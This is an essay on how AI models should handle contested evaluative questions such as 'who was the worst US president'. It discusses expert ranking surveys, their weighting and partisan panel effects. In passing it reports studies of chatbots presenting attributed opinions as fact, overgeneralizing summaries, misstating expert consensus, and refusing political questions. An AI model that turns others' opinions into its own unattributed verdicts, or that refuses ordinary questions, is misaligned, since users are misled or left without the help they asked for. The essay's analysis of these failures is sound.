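# Should AI models defer to expert surveys on contested evaluative judgments?

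## The question and the three ways a model can answer it

People ask AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for judgments as well as facts, like which film is the greatest, which economist is the most important or which president was the worst. For some of these questions, researchers have already run an *expert ranking survey*, in which they ask selected experts to rate a set of items and average the ratings into a ranked list. Historians and political scientists have ranked the presidents of the United States this way since 1948, when the Harvard historian Arthur M. Schlesinger Sr. ran the first well-known poll. A model that has read the results can repeat them, agree with them, ignore them or explain why people disagree about them.

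Take the request "Who was the worst US president?" A model might reply:

> In a survey that two political scientists ran in late 2023, 154 scholars scored every president from 0 to 100. Donald Trump had the lowest average, 10.92, and James Buchanan had the second lowest, 16.71.

This is *reporting*: telling the user what a named group of experts said, without asserting that they are right. The figures are real and come from Rottinghaus and Vaughn's *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey* (2024). A model could also commit itself:

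> James Buchanan's failure harmed the country more than any other president's. Southern states began to secede while he was still in office, he did very little to stop them, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

Here the model gives its *own judgment*, a verdict in its own voice, on reasons it states. This one happens to differ from the survey's result. Had the model named Trump and argued the case from his record, that would have been its own judgment too. Or it might write:

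> People who disagree about this often use different standards. Those who look at the damage that followed tend to name Buchanan, for the slide into civil war, or Andrew Johnson, for obstructing Reconstruction. Many presidential scholars give great weight to constitutional norms, and recent panels of them have ranked Donald Trump last or nearly last. Trump's defenders rate him far higher, citing the economy before the pandemic and the Abraham Accords.

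That is *mapping disagreement*: setting out the main positions, the standards behind them, and who holds them. The user gets no single name.

A model can refuse to answer. When MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked six chatbots which of the last five presidents ranked worst on antisemitism, three named Trump, two ranked him best and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer. But a refusal doesn't help the user with the question, and the harder choice is which kind of substantive answer to give.

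### Reporting and endorsing

"Trump was the worst president" and "scholars surveyed in 2023 rated Trump lowest" have different truth conditions, meaning that different states of the world would make them true. The first, a verdict, is true only if Trump did worse than every other president by the right standard for judging presidents, supposing there is one. The second, a report, is true if his average rating was below everyone else's, which anyone with the responses can confirm. If the scholars misjudged him, the report is still true but the verdict is false. If nobody had run the survey, the report would be false, but Trump's record would be the same. A report also stays true when opinions change, so it will still be true that Schlesinger's historians put Warren Harding last in 1948, whatever anyone comes to think of him.

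A model is *endorsing* when it goes beyond reporting the survey and, on the strength of the survey, asserts in its own voice that the experts' verdict is correct. Unlike a model using its own judgment, it has not weighed Trump's record against Buchanan's. Philosophers call this kind of reliance on experts deference and have competing theories of when it is reasonable.

The presidential debate of June 27, 2024 included a report and a verdict within minutes of each other. Joe Biden reported the scholars' ranking of Trump and added, "He can argue they're wrong, but that's what they voted" (CNN, 2024). Trump gave his own verdict on Biden: "He is the worst in history by far." PolitiFact could look up Biden's claim and rated it true, although he got the number of scholars slightly wrong and spoke of meetings when there had only been an online form. There was no comparable document for checking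 Trump's claim. PBS News then posted the clip under a headline in which Biden says that Trump is the worst president in American history, with no mention of the scholars.

Researchers have found language models making the same mistake in several settings. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. They describe an "attribution drift", in which a senator's opinion at a hearing came back as an uncontested statement about the app. Even when a tool hedged, it would write that something "is seen as" dangerous without specifying who saw it that way. The study covered 40 responses and used one annotator, so it is better evidence that the drift occurs than of how often. In a much larger 2025 study by the EBU and BBC, journalists at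 public broadcasters rated some 2,700 answers to common news questions and found a significant failure to separate opinion from fact in 6% of them. In one, Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact.

Some of the drift is grammatical. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. They looked for past-tense findings about particular people ("patients in the trial improved") that had become general claims in the present tense ("the treatment helps"). The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain such broad claims as human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models for accuracy, if anything, made them overgeneralize more. The Claude models showed no significant tendency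 to overgeneralize, while Llama 3.3 did so in around 70% of cases. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Still, "scholars surveyed in 2023 rated Trump lowest" is the kind of sentence at risk, since a summarizer can drop the past tense, the date and the limited group of people, leaving "Trump is the worst president".

Attributions are also among the first words a model cuts when it has to save space. Many AI systems compress earlier conversations into short notes for later use. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) found that the loss of sources and hedges was concentrated in notes made from conversational hearsay and rare in notes made from business email. In a follow-up experiment, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the hedge or source either in parentheses or in its own labelled field. Under one tight word limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the claim as bare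 fact 28% of the time when the qualifier was in parentheses and 11% of the time when it had its own label. So a model may report a survey's judgment correctly at first, then endorse that judgment later when working from its own notes.

Measuring the slide is harder than it looks. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) offers a simple index, the attribution rate:

AR = n_self / (n_self + n_third)

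Here n_self counts phrases such as "I think" in a response, and n_third counts phrases such as "experts argue". An answer that only reports others' views scores near 0, and an openly personal answer scores near 1. A response with neither kind of phrase has no score and doesn't count toward the average, so the index misses endorsements stated without such phrases, such as "Trump was the worst president".

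*Is Donald Trump the worst president the US has ever had?*, a page from the AI company Opper, gives six models' answers to a question close to the running one. The models had to vote yes or no. All six voted no, and most relied on historians' views. Gemini 3.1 Pro started from what it called the long-term consensus of historians, that Buchanan or Johnson was worst, and used a "therefore" to get from there to its own "no". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that scholars consistently rank Buchanan, Pierce and Johnson below Trump. One panel did so in 2021, but the Presidential Greatness Project's panels ranked Trump last in both 2018 and 2024. Grok 4.1 Fast placed him "around 40th-45th out of 45 presidents, not last", though 45th of 45 is last. The page is undated and covers a single run, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the forced vote pushed them towards a verdict. Still, the answers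 show how a model can base a judgment it presents as its own on a claim about what experts think, even when that claim is shaky.

### How an expert ranking survey works

Researchers who run such a survey first choose a *panel*, the experts whose answers will count. For the 2024 edition of the Presidential Greatness Project, the political scientists Brandon Rottinghaus and Justin Vaughn invited 525 people: current and recent members of the American Political Science Association's section on the presidency, and scholars who had recently published peer-reviewed work in the field. They received 154 usable responses. By the project's own count, 95 came from Democrats and 15 from Republicans.

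Next they set a scale. Rottinghaus and Vaughn asked scholars to score each president's "overall greatness" from 0 to 100, where 0 meant failure, 50 average and 100 great. Each scholar had to decide what greatness consists of. The broadcaster C-SPAN instead asks historians to score each president on ten qualities, including crisis leadership and moral authority, and weights them equally.

Then they collect the ratings, in this case through an online form open from November 15 to December 31, 2023. Scholars could leave a president unrated.

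Finally they average and sort. If n scholars rated a president, and r₁ to rₙ are their scores, the president's rating is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

and the list runs from the highest R to the lowest. Abraham Lincoln came first, with 93.87, and Trump last.

Nobody on the panel had to answer the question "Who was the worst?" Last place went to the president with the lowest average score, who may not be the one most scholars consider the worst. If three scholars give president A scores of 90, 10 and 10, and each gives president B 35, A averages 36.7 and B averages 35. B finishes last, although two of the three scholars think A was worse. This need not have happened with Trump, whose average is very low, though individual scores for him ranged from 0 to 100. "Scholars rated Trump lowest" means that his average score was the lowest. Biden said roughly that scholars "voted him the worst", which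 is inaccurate because the panel held no such vote.

Sorting presidents by score also hides how far apart their scores are. Trump and Buchanan are in adjacent places, but their scores differ by almost six points. John Adams and Biden are also adjacent, at 13th and 14th, and have the same score of 62.66.

Even a model that only reports survey results has to choose its numbers carefully. Rottinghaus and Vaughn give Lincoln's average as 95.03 in their text and 93.87 in their table. The table is probably right, because the survey announcement from the University of Houston, where Rottinghaus teaches, gives his average as 93.9. But the announcement also gives the number of completed responses as 191 instead of 154, and that difference is harder to resolve.

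### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model's verdict on Buchanan comes from its training and often from a web search, not from an answer someone typed in. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes the surveys, news stories about them, encyclopedia tables that compile them and complaints that the panels are biased. A second round of training, in which human or automated graders score sample answers, shapes the model's tone and its readiness to offer opinions. Companies publish some of their aims for this stage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In another post, OpenAI says the model should give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Other developers have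 made different choices. When researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, only Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. Many chatbots now also search the web when asked a question and write from what they find. In the exercise by the EBU and BBC, Radio-Canada counted 108 sources that ChatGPT had cited to it, and 58% were Wikipedia pages. A search on a question about presidents could easily lead to Wikipedia's long table of past surveys.

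A chatbot's answer can change without the user doing anything. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations rate the long-term effect on the country of 40 actions by the last four administrations, from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Claude Sonnet 5's scores shifted on exactly the six days when it reported a later training cutoff than usual. Mistral's scores shifted mid-month, when its chat interface changed. A user would have had little or no way to notice either shift.

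The configurations produced the same order of administrations, from highest to lowest: Obama's (average +2.65), Biden's (+2.04), Trump's first (−0.67) and Trump's second (−2.95). Models do rate presidents when a prompt requires a number. However, Vasilyev reran the prompt whenever a chatbot refused, and one of the tested models, Claude Opus 5, had helped choose the 40 actions, so the averages should not be treated as a neutral ranking.

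### One default, a billion readers

More than a billion people now use AI systems. Most of them will not specify whether they want a report, a judgment or a map of the dispute, so they will get the developer's default, which reaches more people than any textbook on the presidency ever has. Textbook readers can also compare other books and usually have a teacher to ask. Someone who doubts a chatbot can ask another one, but that may be a weaker check than it seems. In Vasilyev's data, two different configurations asked about the same action on the same day disagreed only 4.3% of the time on whether it had helped or harmed the country. Models do not agree under every wording, though. When Opper asked six models whether Trump was *one of* the worst presidents, they split three to three.

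## What makes a judgment evaluative and contested

Two historians can agree on everything James Buchanan and Donald Trump did in office and still disagree about which of them was worse. C-SPAN (2021) had 142 historians and other observers of the presidency score 44 presidents. Trump, who had just finished his first term, came last for moral authority. Buchanan came last for crisis leadership, according to the scores in KTVZ's *Experts rank the best US presidents of all time*. Historians therefore have reason to name Buchanan if they care most about crisis leadership, or Trump if they care most about moral authority. Further research on either man might not reduce their disagreement.

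### Facts, standards and weights

An *evaluative judgment* is a judgment that something is good, bad, better or worse by some standard. A verdict such as "he was a great president" depends on facts about the record, standards that determine which of those facts count, and weights for how much each standard matters. It is a fact that South Carolina seceded in December 1860, while Buchanan was president. One standard is that a president should hold the country together. Its weight is how much it matters compared with, say, honesty.

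Take two invented presidents and three standards, and suppose that everyone accepts these scores out of 10:

| | Crisis leadership | Economy | Equal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| President A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| President B | 5 | 8 | 6 |

If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are a president's scores, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1, the overall verdict is

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

With equal weights, A gets 6.0 and B gets 6.3, so B ranks as the better president. If crisis leadership instead gets half the weight and the other two standards get a quarter each, A gets 6.75 and B gets 6.0, so A ranks higher, though nobody has learned anything new about either president. If the other two standards share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the weight on crisis leadership passes about 38%.

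The example is slightly oversimplified, because deciding that A's conduct in a crisis deserved a 9 is itself partly evaluative. But changing the weights can also reorder real presidents. The Siena Research Institute's *Presidents 2010 Rank by Category* (2010), which covers 43 presidents, ranks Richard Nixon 30th overall and Jimmy Carter 32nd. Nixon is 11th for foreign policy accomplishments and Carter 29th, while for integrity Carter is 7th and Nixon is last. Giving integrity enough extra weight will put Carter ahead.

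Presidential scholars know that their own rankings are evaluative and contested. Pfiffner (2000), in *Ranking the Presidents*, calls the exercise irresistible and takes part in it enthusiastically, but his most important reservation is that scholars don't agree on the criteria, or on how to balance personal qualities against an administration's achievements. He quotes the presidential scholar Fred Greenstein, who thought presidential greatness "sort of nonsensical" because it is a value judgment. Greenstein's own book assessed modern presidents on six separate criteria and left readers to decide how much weight to give each.

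### Words that describe and judge at once

Some evaluative words reveal more than others about the standard behind them. Philosophers call words such as "good", "bad" and "right" *thin*, and words such as "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" *thick*. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) explains that applying a thick term involves both an evaluation and a good deal of description. When applied to presidents, "great" and "worst" are close to the thin end, because they express praise or condemnation without specifying what for.

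"Corrupt" is a thick term because it expresses condemnation and also implies that somebody abused an office for gain, which evidence can confirm or refute. Warren Harding's interior secretary went to prison for taking a bribe over oil leases, so someone who calls the Harding administration corrupt can point to a court record. To call Harding a bad president, they would first have to say what makes a president bad.

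Thick words can also carry a judgment into what looks like plain description. A model that writes of Andrew Jackson's "bold" use of the veto, or his "ruthless" removal of the Cherokee, has begun to judge him before reaching a verdict. Philosophers disagree about how description and evaluation fit together in a thick term. If nobody can fully separate them, the line between facts and standards will sometimes blur. In practice, a writer can usually choose more neutral words and report, for example, who paid whom and for what.

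### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie examines why some arguments over evaluative words never end, even among people who know the subject and argue well. His examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He asks the reader to imagine a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and another on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, and they try to win over everyone else.

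In Gallie's account an *essentially contested concept* has these features:

- It credits someone with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, although people praise it as a whole.
- People can reasonably put those parts in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what the achievement looks like, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others use the word differently, and uses it against them.

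"Great president" was not one of Gallie's examples, but it fits all five. The third is the disagreement over weights again.

A dispute can have these features even when people are only using one word for two different things. Suppose one person calls Jackson great, meaning that he changed the country, and another denies it, meaning that he did terrible things. Once they notice the difference, they may find that they agree on both points. Gallie therefore also requires that the rivals all take their idea of the achievement from a common exemplar, and that their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop that achievement.

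Abraham Lincoln could serve as the exemplar, since he came first in most of the major polls that Pfiffner reviewed. People who admire Lincoln above all for saving the Union will see some resemblance in Jackson, who faced down South Carolina when it tried to nullify a federal tariff. Those who admire Lincoln above all for ending slavery will see very little, because Jackson held people in slavery and signed the Indian Removal Act.

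Gallie admits that the final condition is usually very difficult to establish. Arguing about greatness has not obviously produced better presidents. Pfiffner argues more modestly that ranking presidents forces people to say what they value in a leader, which they also need to know when they vote.

Gallie thought these disputes were more than matters of taste. A fine performance by the fast bowlers may convert a wavering supporter of another team and merely impress the loyal ones, who can still recognize that it counts for something. In the same way, an admirer of Jackson can grant that the deaths on the Trail of Tears count heavily against him and still call him great. But Gallie denied that any general principle could decide between the sides.

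In Gallie's example, one team has the largest and loudest following at any moment, and he supposes that everyone, including its rivals, would acknowledge it as the "effective" champions. The rivals can do so without agreeing that it plays best. A survey of scholars identifies something like an effective champion, the president whose record appeals most to the people on the panel. A dissenter can accept that result without changing their mind.

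### Contested, uncertain, vague or merely heated

A judgment is *contested* when informed people who share the same facts still disagree about it because they apply different standards or weigh them differently. Several other kinds of question can be mistaken for contested judgments.

The answer to "How fast did the economy grow under Theodore Roosevelt?" is uncertain. According to MeasuringWorth's *The Relative Performance of the Economy under the Presidents* (2026), early figures for prices and output are far less accurate than later ones. Economists may disagree, but better records would settle the question. "Is Ronald Reagan a recent president?" is vague because "recent" has no sharp boundary. Once two people agree on a cutoff year, they have nothing left to argue about. Gallie also calls contested concepts "persistently vague", but he means that one proper use of the word is no sure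 guide to the next.

Whether Buchanan was a failure as president is an evaluative question but hardly a contested one. On C-SPAN's ten scores, he ranked between 42nd (for administrative skills) and 44th out of 44 presidents. A historian who cared about only one of the ten, whichever it was, would still place him near the bottom. A defender would have to challenge the scores themselves or propose a standard that C-SPAN left out. Some uncertainty remains, since nobody knows whether a better president could have prevented secession in 1860. Whether Buchanan was the worst president is a much more open question, because Trump did worse on some of the ten scores.

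Whether Jackson was a great president is fully contested. His admirers and critics can agree about the nullification crisis, the fight over the national bank and the expulsion of Native Americans from their land, and still weigh them differently. Jackson placed 22nd in C-SPAN's 2021 survey, down from 13th in 2009. Smithsonian magazine's *Who Were the Best and Worst Presidents Ever* suggests that historians may be taking his treatment of Native Americans more seriously. If so, they are weighing mostly the same evidence differently.

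"Was the 2020 US election stolen?" is a question of fact, even though it starts angrier arguments than either question about the 19th century. "Stolen" is a thick word, and its descriptive part requires that someone changed the outcome by fraud. Recounts, audits and dozens of court cases found no fraud on that scale, so the answer is no. Both sides accept the relevant standard, that changing the result by fraud would be theft, but they disagree about whether it happened.

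Some people who say the 2020 election was "stolen" mean, when pressed, that states changed their voting rules unfairly or that the press favored Joe Biden. Those are different, partly evaluative claims that need separate answers. The encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* reports a distinction drawn by the critic Clarke. Calling a concept contested only describes the dispute, while calling it contestable attributes part of the dispute to the concept itself. The long fight over the 2020 result reflects American politics far more than the concept of a stolen election.

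### C-SPAN's ten scores

C-SPAN's survey scores each standard separately and fixes the weights in advance. Participants rate every president from 1 ("not effective") to 10 ("very effective") on ten qualities, which count equally. The Day lists these as the president's handling of crises, the economy, foreign affairs and Congress; running of the government; public persuasion; agenda-setting; moral authority; pursuit of equal justice; and performance within the context of the times.

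Both the choice of qualities and the equal weights are open to dispute. An opinion piece from the University of Central Florida objects to "economic management" as a standard for early presidents, because nobody in the 19th century expected a president to manage the economy. When the 2021 results came out, Edna Greene Medford, a historian at Howard University who advises C-SPAN, said that slaveholding presidents were still at or near the top and that historians were still "discounting" the significance of racial injustice. Some of that discounting comes from the equal weights. Equal justice is one of ten categories, so even the lowest possible score on it can directly lower a president's result by no more than a tenth of the maximum total.

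In June 2026, the online magazine Public Seminar published an analysis that treats the tenth category, performance within the context of the times, as an overall rating. It finds that in the 2017 data the nine specific scores account for about 98.5% of the variation in the tenth, so anyone who knew a president's other nine scores could predict it almost exactly. Averaging all ten therefore adds a less visible weighting, because it counts much the same judgment twice.

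A little algebra shows what this does. Let s₁ to s₉ be the nine specific scores and T the tenth. If T is close to a weighted average of the nine, with weights b₁ to b₉ that add up to 1, then

(s₁ + … + s₉ + T) / 10 ≈ [(1 + b₁)s₁ + … + (1 + b₉)s₉] / 10

A category that has no influence on T, the tenth category's score, makes up 10% of the final result. A category that hypothetically supplied 30% of T would make up 13%. The official weights are equal, but the effective weights favour whatever the historians considered when they scored the tenth category. Public Seminar's analysis finds that crisis leadership, vision, economic management and public persuasion gain from this, while equal justice and administrative skills lose.

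The 98.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. C-SPAN lists the tenth category as another characteristic of leadership, and a historian could read it as an allowance for presidents who served in hard times. Statista's *Ranking of U.S. presidents by historians during the C-SPAN Presidential Historians Survey* shows that category scores are strongly correlated, with exceptions such as Lyndon Johnson, who was 2nd on equal justice and 39th on another measure. With such correlated scores, any nine might predict the remaining one rather well. It would help to know how closely the other nine predict, for example, crisis leadership.

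The analysis also ranks the presidents in the 2021 survey by the tenth score alone. About two-thirds change places, 52% by one or two ranks and 16% by three to five. Nixon and Carter each drop four places and Trump drops one, while Barack Obama and George W. Bush stay put. Small changes in score are enough to cause these shifts, because presidents in the middle of the table have similar scores. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the double counting, which would require removing the tenth score and keeping the other nine.

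As a remedy, Public Seminar proposes basing the headline ranking on the overall score and publishing the rest as background. It likens this to the polls that Arthur Schlesinger Sr. and his son ran between 1948 and 1996. The Schlesingers asked historians to sort presidents into classes from "great" to "failure", and each historian decided which standards to apply. Rottinghaus and Vaughn's 0-to-100 greatness score also leaves that choice to each scholar.

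An overall score avoids the double counting and lets historians use standards that no form lists, but it doesn't show how they weighted those standards. If one of Schlesinger's historians called Jackson great and another called him average, a reader can't tell whether they disagreed about what he did or about what matters in a president. C-SPAN's category scores are more useful here because a reader who thinks equal justice should count for half can recalculate the total with that weight.

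### Can a formula remove the value judgment?

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, tried to rank presidents without relying on historians' judgments. Taylor (2012) argues in *An Economic Ranking of the US Presidents, 1789–2009* that most evaluations of presidents suffer from partisan bias and subjective judgment, or mix the economy with other matters. He used statistics on growth, unemployment, inflation, government debt, the balance of payments, income inequality, the strength of the currency, interest rates and stock market returns to calculate a grade point average for each president, on the 0-to-4 scale used in American schools.

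RTTNews' *Economic Ranking Of U.S. Presidents* reports that Franklin Roosevelt came first with 4.0. Harding, whom Schlesinger's historians had put last in 1948, shared second place with Rutherford Hayes and William McKinley on 3.80. Lincoln got 1.33 and Jackson 0.60. Georgia Tech stressed in its announcement of the study that Taylor had not used historical or ethical judgments to adjust the findings.

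Once Taylor has fixed the measures and the method, he cannot lower Harding's score for the scandals or raise Lincoln's for his reputation, and anyone with the same data can check the result. But he first had to choose the measures. Counting debt and a weak currency against a president penalizes those who fight large wars, whatever the wars were for. Leaving out emancipation gives Lincoln no direct credit for the largest change in the condition of American workers in the 19th century.

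A rival formula shows how much depends on this choice. History News Network's *Ranking the Presidents* (2004) describes one by the economists Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway, who used federal spending as a share of output, the size of government and inflation. Harding again did well, coming third on spending and first on government size and inflation combined. Roosevelt came last on spending and last in the ranking that combined all their measures, where Lincoln was next to last and Andrew Johnson was second from the top. Taylor, Vedder and Gallaway could agree on every statistic from the 1930s and still place Roosevelt at opposite ends of the list. Output and employment recovered strongly from the depths of the Depression while the federal government grew enormously, and whether the government's growth counts against Roosevelt depends on what governments are for.

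Similar choices arise even within "the economy". A Washington Examiner writer built a formula from inflation, unemployment and growth, compared the results with C-SPAN's scores for economic management, and declared the historians "sometimes dead wrong". The historians may have been wrong, but the comparison shows this only if those three numbers are the right test of good management. A president can also preside over a boom without causing it. *Comparing Presidents' Economic Policy Leadership* (2009) notes that presidents have discretion over taxes and spending, but that markets, foreign institutions and divided authority at home limit what they can achieve. It sets out criteria for leadership before measuring anything. Taylor tried several time lags between a president's actions and their results, and concedes that luck plays some part.

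Taylor's ranking is good evidence about how the economy fared under each president, by measures that many people would accept. It is much weaker evidence about who was a great president, and Taylor doesn't treat it as settling that question. When asked about Lincoln's poor grade, he said that wars mean printing money and going into debt, but that holding a country together can matter more than its economy.

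## Bias among expert raters and the effect of who is on the panel

Donald Trump's score of 10.92 out of 100 in the 2024 survey is an average across three groups of scholars who rated him very differently. Republicans on the panel gave him 31.38, Democrats 6.66, and independents and others 13.96. The overall score is close to the Democratic one because Democrats outnumbered everyone else. If Rottinghaus and Vaughn had recruited more Republicans who rated Trump similarly, his score would have been higher even with every existing rating unchanged.

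A *panel effect* is a difference in a survey's result that comes from who is on the panel. *Rater bias* is a systematic tilt in an expert's ratings caused by something other than the merits of what they are rating, such as party loyalty. The choice of panel can shift a result even when nobody on it is biased, and the biases of scholars on opposite sides can cancel each other out. Critics of the presidential surveys tend to treat panel effects and rater bias as the same thing.

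Suppose a panel consists of k groups. If p₁ to pₖ are their shares of the panel, and m₁ to mₖ are the average scores they give a president, the published mean is

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₖmₖ

Any bias among the raters is contained in each group's average rating. Whoever recruits the panel sets each group's share of it, and these shares affect the overall score only when the groups' averages differ. Lincoln's averages among Republicans, Democrats and independents were 94.31, 94.73 and 91.48, so any mix of the three groups would have scored him between 91 and 95. Trump's score could have been anywhere from about 7 to 31, depending on the mix.

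### What a gap between groups shows

Republican scholars gave Ronald Reagan an average of 80.56 in 2024 and Democratic scholars gave him 58.64. It is tempting to read the 22-point gap as the size of somebody's bias. Suppose there is a score q that Reagan deserves, and that the two groups miss it by b_R and b_D. Then

m_R − m_D = (q + b_R) − (q + b_D) = b_R − b_D

and q has dropped out. The same gap would appear if Republicans overrated Reagan by 22 points, if Democrats underrated him by 22, or if each group was wrong by 11.

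There may also be no single correct value of q. A scholar who thinks the federal government should do less will probably vote Republican and admire Reagan, both because of her views on government, so her party hasn't distorted her view of him. On a contested judgment like this one, a gap between raters from different parties can be partly or even wholly a disagreement about standards.

In 2018, independent scholars scored Barack Obama, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy about as low as Republican scholars did but, like Democrats, scored George W. Bush much lower than Republicans did. That is roughly what one would expect if the scholars on each side were generous to their own presidents. It is only a hint, though, because scholars who decline a party label have politics too, and there is no reason to treat their average as the correct one.

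An experiment can test for bias more directly by holding the merits of a statement fixed and changing something that shouldn't matter. The economists Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang showed 2,425 of their peers in 19 countries statements by prominent economists, and randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream figure, a less mainstream one or no one. Participants agreed less with the same statement when it had a less mainstream name or no name attached, and the size of the effect depended on their own politics. Yet 82% of them said that people should judge a statement by its content alone.

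Javdani and Chang found that the names attached to the statements affected specialists and non-specialists about equally. A name can be legitimate evidence, since a careful economist is more likely to be right than a careless one. But if raters had used the names only as evidence, specialists should have relied on them less, because they could assess the statements themselves.

Researchers can't run the same test on the presidents, because every scholar who scores Reagan knows his party. Instead, they have to look for bias in the ratings themselves.

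### The shared-party bonus

The most careful attempt, *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* (Rottinghaus, Eady and Vaughn, 2020), uses the 2018 edition of the same survey. According to Brookings' *Comparing Trump to the greatest—and the most polarizing—presidents in US history*, Rottinghaus and Vaughn invited 320 members of the American Political Science Association's presidency section, and 170 completed the form. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that just over 57% of respondents were Democrats, 13% Republicans and 27% independents.

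The online appendix to *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* describes a regression, which in simplified form is

rating = a + β × (same party) + (effects of the president's record) + error

Each scholar has their own value of a, called a *fixed effect*, which accounts for how generously that scholar rates presidents in general. "Same party" equals 1 when the scholar and the president share a party and 0 when they don't. β therefore estimates how many extra points scholars give to presidents of their own party, compared with the same scholars' ratings of other presidents. The record consists of eight measures, including economic growth, years in office, years at war and whether there was a scandal.

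Sharing a party with a president added 3.6 points to an expert's rating on the 100-point scale, and 7.7 points for post-war presidents alone. The standard errors are about 0.8 and 1.2, so neither effect is likely to be due to chance. According to the article, party and ideology alter the ratings, "albeit slightly".

How much this matters to the published list depends on the panel. If everyone gives the same bonus β to their own side, a Democratic president gains β times the Democratic share of the panel, and a Republican president gains β times the Republican share. The net advantage to Democrats is

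β × (Democratic share − Republican share)

which for post-war presidents in 2018 comes to 7.7 × (0.57 − 0.13), or about 3.4 points. That is nothing at the top of the table, where Lincoln is out of reach. In the crowded middle it is a lot. On the 2024 list, 2.5 points separate 13th place from 18th.

The estimate has a weakness because the model describes each president only by those eight measures. If post-war Democratic presidents did better in some way that the measures miss, the estimated shared-party bonus would include part of that difference, because most raters were Democrats. If post-war Republicans did better, the true bonus would be larger than 7.7. Some other coefficients are strange enough to suggest that the measures work poorly. Assassination adds 27 points in the full sample and subtracts 28 in the post-war one, where Kennedy is the only case. According to the appendix, leaving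 assassination out hardly changes the shared-party estimate.

A cruder check using the 2024 table avoids the problem by comparing the two parties' scores for the same presidents. From Harry Truman onwards, Democratic scholars gave Democratic presidents an average of 7.5 points more than Republican scholars did, and gave Republican presidents 15.8 points less. The average bonus is half the sum of those figures, or 11.7 points. This estimate is calculated from the published averages and includes very few Republican scholars, but it suggests that the bonus hasn't shrunk since 2018 and may well have grown.

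Scholars of the same party also disagree. Brookings reports that in 2018 Democrats uniformly gave Trump low scores, while some Republicans rated him quite high and others very low. The parties differed most over Obama that year, followed by Johnson and Kennedy, but by 2024 they differed most over Trump.

### Do professors favor Democratic presidents?

Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon made the best-known case that expert raters are biased. Their study covers presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush, and its abstract, reprinted in Washington Monthly's *Presidential rankings are usually conducted by professors* (2011), reports that academics rank Democratic presidents ten places higher on average than Republican ones. The Washington Times (2011) instead reported that academics rank Republicans about ten places lower *than the public would*. The newspaper's version compares academics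 with the public, while the abstract compares Democratic presidents with Republican ones, and that gap might be due to the presidents themselves rather than to bias among the raters.

Joan Hoff, a historian and former president of the Center for the Study of the Presidency, told the paper that the real explanation was war, because Woodrow Wilson, Franklin Roosevelt and Truman, all highly ranked Democrats, happened to govern during major conflicts. In the 1980s the psychologist Dean Simonton also included years as a wartime commander-in-chief in his short list of predictors of presidential greatness, along with time in office, assassination, scandal and a reputation as a war hero. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the 2024 survey's directors wrote that military victories and "institutional expansion" have typically driven higher rankings.

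The evidence on war is mixed. In the 2018 regression, each year at war lowered a president's score by about one point, or by three points among post-war presidents, after controlling for years in office and other variables. Winning a war lowered the score slightly in the full sample but raised it by almost five points in the post-war sample. With only 44 presidents and a handful of large wars, the regression is weak evidence about the effect of war. Facing a crisis doesn't guarantee a high rating either, since Lincoln and Buchanan faced the same one and scholars put them at opposite ends of the list.

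Uscinski and Simon's evidence addresses this objection because it compares different raters of the same presidents. C-SPAN viewers rated Democratic presidents lower and Republican presidents higher than the academics C-SPAN surveyed did. A 2005 survey that gave liberal and conservative academics equal weight also showed a smaller Democratic advantage.

The political scientist John Sides, writing in Washington Monthly, was willing to believe in partisan bias but doubted that comparing professors with viewers could isolate it, because viewers might have different ideas about what presidents can do. He cited research by the economist Bryan Caplan and colleagues, which found that the public greatly overestimates the influence of the president and Congress on the quality of public schools, and underestimates their influence on the budget, compared with experts on American politics. Adjusting for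 demographics and ideology made little difference to these gaps. A viewer and a professor could therefore disagree about a president because one of them is wrong about what presidents can do.

Party mattered less in an earlier survey. In 1982, the historians Robert Murray and Tim Blessing compared the rankings of 190 liberal and 50 conservative historians. The two groups agreed on nine of the top ten presidents, with liberals adding Lyndon Johnson and conservatives adding Dwight Eisenhower. They also agreed on six of the bottom seven, with liberals adding Calvin Coolidge and conservatives adding Jimmy Carter. Both groups put Warren Harding last. The disagreements fall where politics would predict, and Blessing still argues in *Reflections on the Findings of Uscinski and Simon* (2011) that historians' personal and political biases show in their rankings.

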